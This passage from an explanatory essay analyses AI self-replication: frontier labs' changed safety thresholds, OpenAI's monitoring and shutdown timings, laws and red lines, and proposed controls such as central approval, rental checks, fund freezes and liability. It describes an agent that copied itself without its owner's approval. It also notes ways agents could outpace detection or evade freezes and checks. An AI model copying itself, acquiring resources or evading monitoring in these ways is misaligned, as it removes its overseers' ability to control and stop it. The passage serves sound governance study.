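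### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's rules changed in a similar way, according to the Live in the Future blog post *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*. In 2023, self-replication was one of the abilities that would trigger a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. In late 2024, Anthropic made it a "checkpoint" that no longer triggered those safeguards automatically. In February 2026, it dropped self-replication from the ASL-3 thresholds.

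The blog post argues that the companies loosened their rules in "near-perfect lockstep" with the models' improvement, but its own dates don't fit this well. Anthropic's first change and OpenAI's both came before the release of Claude Opus 4, which made a working copy in only 6% of Palisade's runs. So the companies demoted self-replication mostly while their models were still bad at it, and there is no sign that they did so to release a model that had failed the test. It is still concerning that neither company had a threshold that self-replication alone would cross by the time Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%.

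Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a threshold that a model reached by acquiring resources on its own and using them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version no longer included this threshold. Its approach to loss of control focused on deception, specifically whether a model could reason well enough to undermine human oversight.

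### Changes since the 2026 tests

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, most of which, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), dates to 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites as reasons the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that the company's Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, but not Palisade's results from May. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that level two weeks later. The stricter rules for models at that level will also cover an agent that copies itself by breaking into well-protected machines. A model that is a mediocre hacker but good at earning money and renting servers would not trigger them.

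OpenAI has also improved its ability to shut down copies running on its own computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers safeguards at each stage from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI trains models without internet access, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has gone online anyway. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

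Noticing a problem takes much longer. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes per copy, so an equally fast agent might make one or two copies before anyone used the 35-second switch.

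OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a lot. The agent in the earlier example costs $1 an hour to run and has a weekly surplus of $32. If monitoring added 20% to its running costs, it would cost $33.60 a week and turn that surplus into a loss of $1.60. Unmonitored agents would be cheaper to run, so competition would favour them unless everyone had to pay for monitoring.

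### What laws and red lines require

Scientists and governments have addressed loss of control, and often self-replication by name, in several texts. Most of them bind nobody.

| Text | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments to the White House (July 2023) | Testing whether models can "self-replicate" | Seven AI companies, by promise only |
| Beijing statement on red lines (March 2024) | No AI system should copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance" | Nobody |
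| EU AI Act, recital 110 (2024) | Models that make copies of themselves, as an example of a systemic risk | Nobody directly, but it helps courts interpret the Act |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework (September 2024) | Self-replication, as one way AI could become uncontrollable | Nobody, because it is guidance |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Self-replication, as a possible source of loss of control | Companies that sign it |
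| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (2025) | Models that evade the control of their developer or user | Developers of the largest models |

The Beijing statement, whose signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, is the strictest. Its rule covers new AI systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies, so an agent could not get around it by installing a different model that was just as good. The shop's agent broke this rule when it made a copy during the outage. Its owner had let it spend money, but he had not approved that copy or helped to make it.

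A *recital* is part of a law's introduction and explains the law's purpose but creates no duties. The EU AI Act's duties are in its articles, which require developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice or in some other way. Meta, whose Llama model replicated in the Fudan tests, declined to sign the code in 2025 but still has to obey the Act.

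The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the smallest model that copied itself in the Palisade tests, on 36 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training takes

$$6 \times (27 \times 10^{9}) \times (36 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.8 \times 10^{24}$$

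operations, a little over half the threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models one by one. But a threshold based on size is a poor fit for this danger, because small models need less hardware and so are easier to spread.

California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with this law and the EU code. It sets a much lower bar for harm than OpenAI's own framework, counting risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also has three tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. The EU code lists self-replication among the causes of lost control, but OpenAI's list omits it. The closest example in the document, from the top tier, is a model that can "acquire resources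 and expand capacity against active countermeasures".

Britain's AISI tests models for self-replication, but it is a research body, not a regulator. None of the texts in the table requires the bicycle seller or his hosting companies to approve or count copies.

### Central control of copying

Müller and his co-authors want to go much further, recommending in a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that people keep the reproduction of AI systems under "absolute and complete" central control. If this worked, it would defeat the third premise, because nobody could build an agent that copies itself at will, and the fourth, because agents could never copy themselves faster than people approved the copies.

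*Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on robots that evolve, proposes making new robots only in a central reproduction centre. Its staff could count the robots, limit how many are made per day, test each one and shut the process down. This is practical for robots because they need a factory, but software needs only a computer, so an authority would have to control the machines where copies run.

Rana and Singh turn the general demand into rules that an auditor could check. An agent may not rent servers or start copies of itself without supervision, its developer must keep records of its lineage, and every variant must carry a digital signature that the developer can revoke. A hosting company would check the signature before running the agent and stop it if the signature lapsed. It is difficult to decide what the signature should cover. If it covers the agent's notes, the shop's agent needs a new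 signature every time it writes down a customer's preference. But signing only the program leaves out the text in which agents differ most easily. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, differences of a few words in the prompt were enough for selection to act on.

Anyone with open weights and their own hardware could evade such a system, and so could a worm on stolen machines or a company in a country that didn't take part. Selection would then favour whatever escaped, as Müller and his co-authors warn, but a leak is tolerable if people remove the escaped copies quickly enough. Suppose that $I$ unapproved copies slip through each day, copy themselves at the rate $\lambda$ and face a removal rate of $\mu$. If $\mu$ is greater than $\lambda$, their number settles at

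$$N = \frac{I}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

With ten leaks a day and the earlier rates of 0.231 for copying and 0.25 for removal, the number of unapproved copies would level off at about 530. At a removal rate of 0.20, it would grow without limit. It would also grow without limit if selection produced copies that were harder to remove. This is the strongest reason to keep the leak small, though it does not mean control has to be perfect.

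Requiring a person to approve every copy would greatly slow down legitimate users. If a retailer's agents start 2,000 copies on a busy day before Christmas, and each approval takes 30 seconds, the approvals take almost 17 hours. The retailer could instead make one decision to allow up to 50 copies at a time until the end of January. No one would control each copy, but the permission would still limit how many could run at once and would end automatically.

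Müller and colleagues argue that when society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They compare the situation with the years before COVID-19, when scientists already knew how animal viruses reach people and governments could have restricted those routes. But the version of the precautionary principle they quote, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, calls only for "cost-effective measures". A cap with an expiry date would easily meet that standard, but central approval of every copy probably would not.

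### Checks on renting servers

Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring, extra costs and human checks for automated server rental, which would weaken the fourth premise by lowering the copying rate. For example, if each new server required a refundable deposit of $500, the agent that saves $32 a week would need almost 26 weeks to afford a copy instead of ten. A shop with one server would hardly notice the deposit, which would cost it $25 a year at 5% interest. A company with 1,000 servers would have $500,000 tied up and would lose $25,000 a year, so it would press for an exemption.

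A human check is cheaper, but it has to cover the number of servers an account rents, not just the account itself. Otherwise, an agent that passes one check, perhaps by hiring a person to do it, could rent a hundred servers with the same account. Neither measure affects agents on stolen machines, and hosting companies that skipped the checks would attract the customers the rule was meant to stop.

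### Freezing an agent's money

Freezing an agent's funds undermines the third premise as well as the fourth, because an agent that can't spend its income can't support itself. Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze than a bank account, but the companies that issue the main stablecoins can block the coins held at a particular address. They could therefore freeze the savings of an agent that holds stablecoins, as Automaton does. An agent could switch to Bitcoin, which has no issuer, but its savings could then lose a third of their value in a bad month.

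The main drawback of freezing accounts is mistakes. If a bank wrongly freezes the shop's account the day before the rent is due, the owner may lose his servers before anyone reads his complaint. Deciding appeals within a day or two would limit the damage but would require staff. An agent could also evade a freeze by splitting its money among many accounts, but only if it did so before anyone identified it.

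### Liability and agents without an owner

Liability weakens the third premise by giving people a reason to keep control of their agents. Courts currently look for the people behind the software. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. They expect liability to be harder to assign for self-replicating agents, because a later copy may behave quite unlike the program its owner installed.

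They also argue that liability won't deter every such project, because it depends on an owner whom a court can identify and who stays accountable, and somebody may release an agent anonymously, as an experiment or out of malice. This is true of a determined enthusiast but much less so of the bicycle seller, who has a name and a billing address and would probably have checked on his agents if he had been liable for every copy they made. Such liability would burden small businesses, which might have to buy insurance or give up useful agents because they couldn't judge the risk.

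Some agents have no owner, for instance because the owner died without heirs. For these, Qu and colleagues consider a limited form of *legal personality*, the status that lets a company own property and be sued. A court could fine such an agent, order it to stop, or require it to carry insurance or post a bond, without giving it anything like human rights. But people could try to avoid liability by blaming the agent for harm they had profited from. Qu and colleagues would therefore let courts seize the agent's funds and keep anyone who materially helped to deploy it or benefited from it partly liable.

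A bond would pay for damage and also slow reproduction. If every agent had to post $10,000, one that saves $32 a week would need six years to afford the bond for a single copy. Most agents would therefore need a sponsor, who would have a reason to monitor them because the sponsor's own money would be at risk. Honest owners would also have to tie up $10,000 for an agent that sells brake pads. An unregistered agent would post no bond, and a court could collect a fine from it only after somebody had found and frozen its money.
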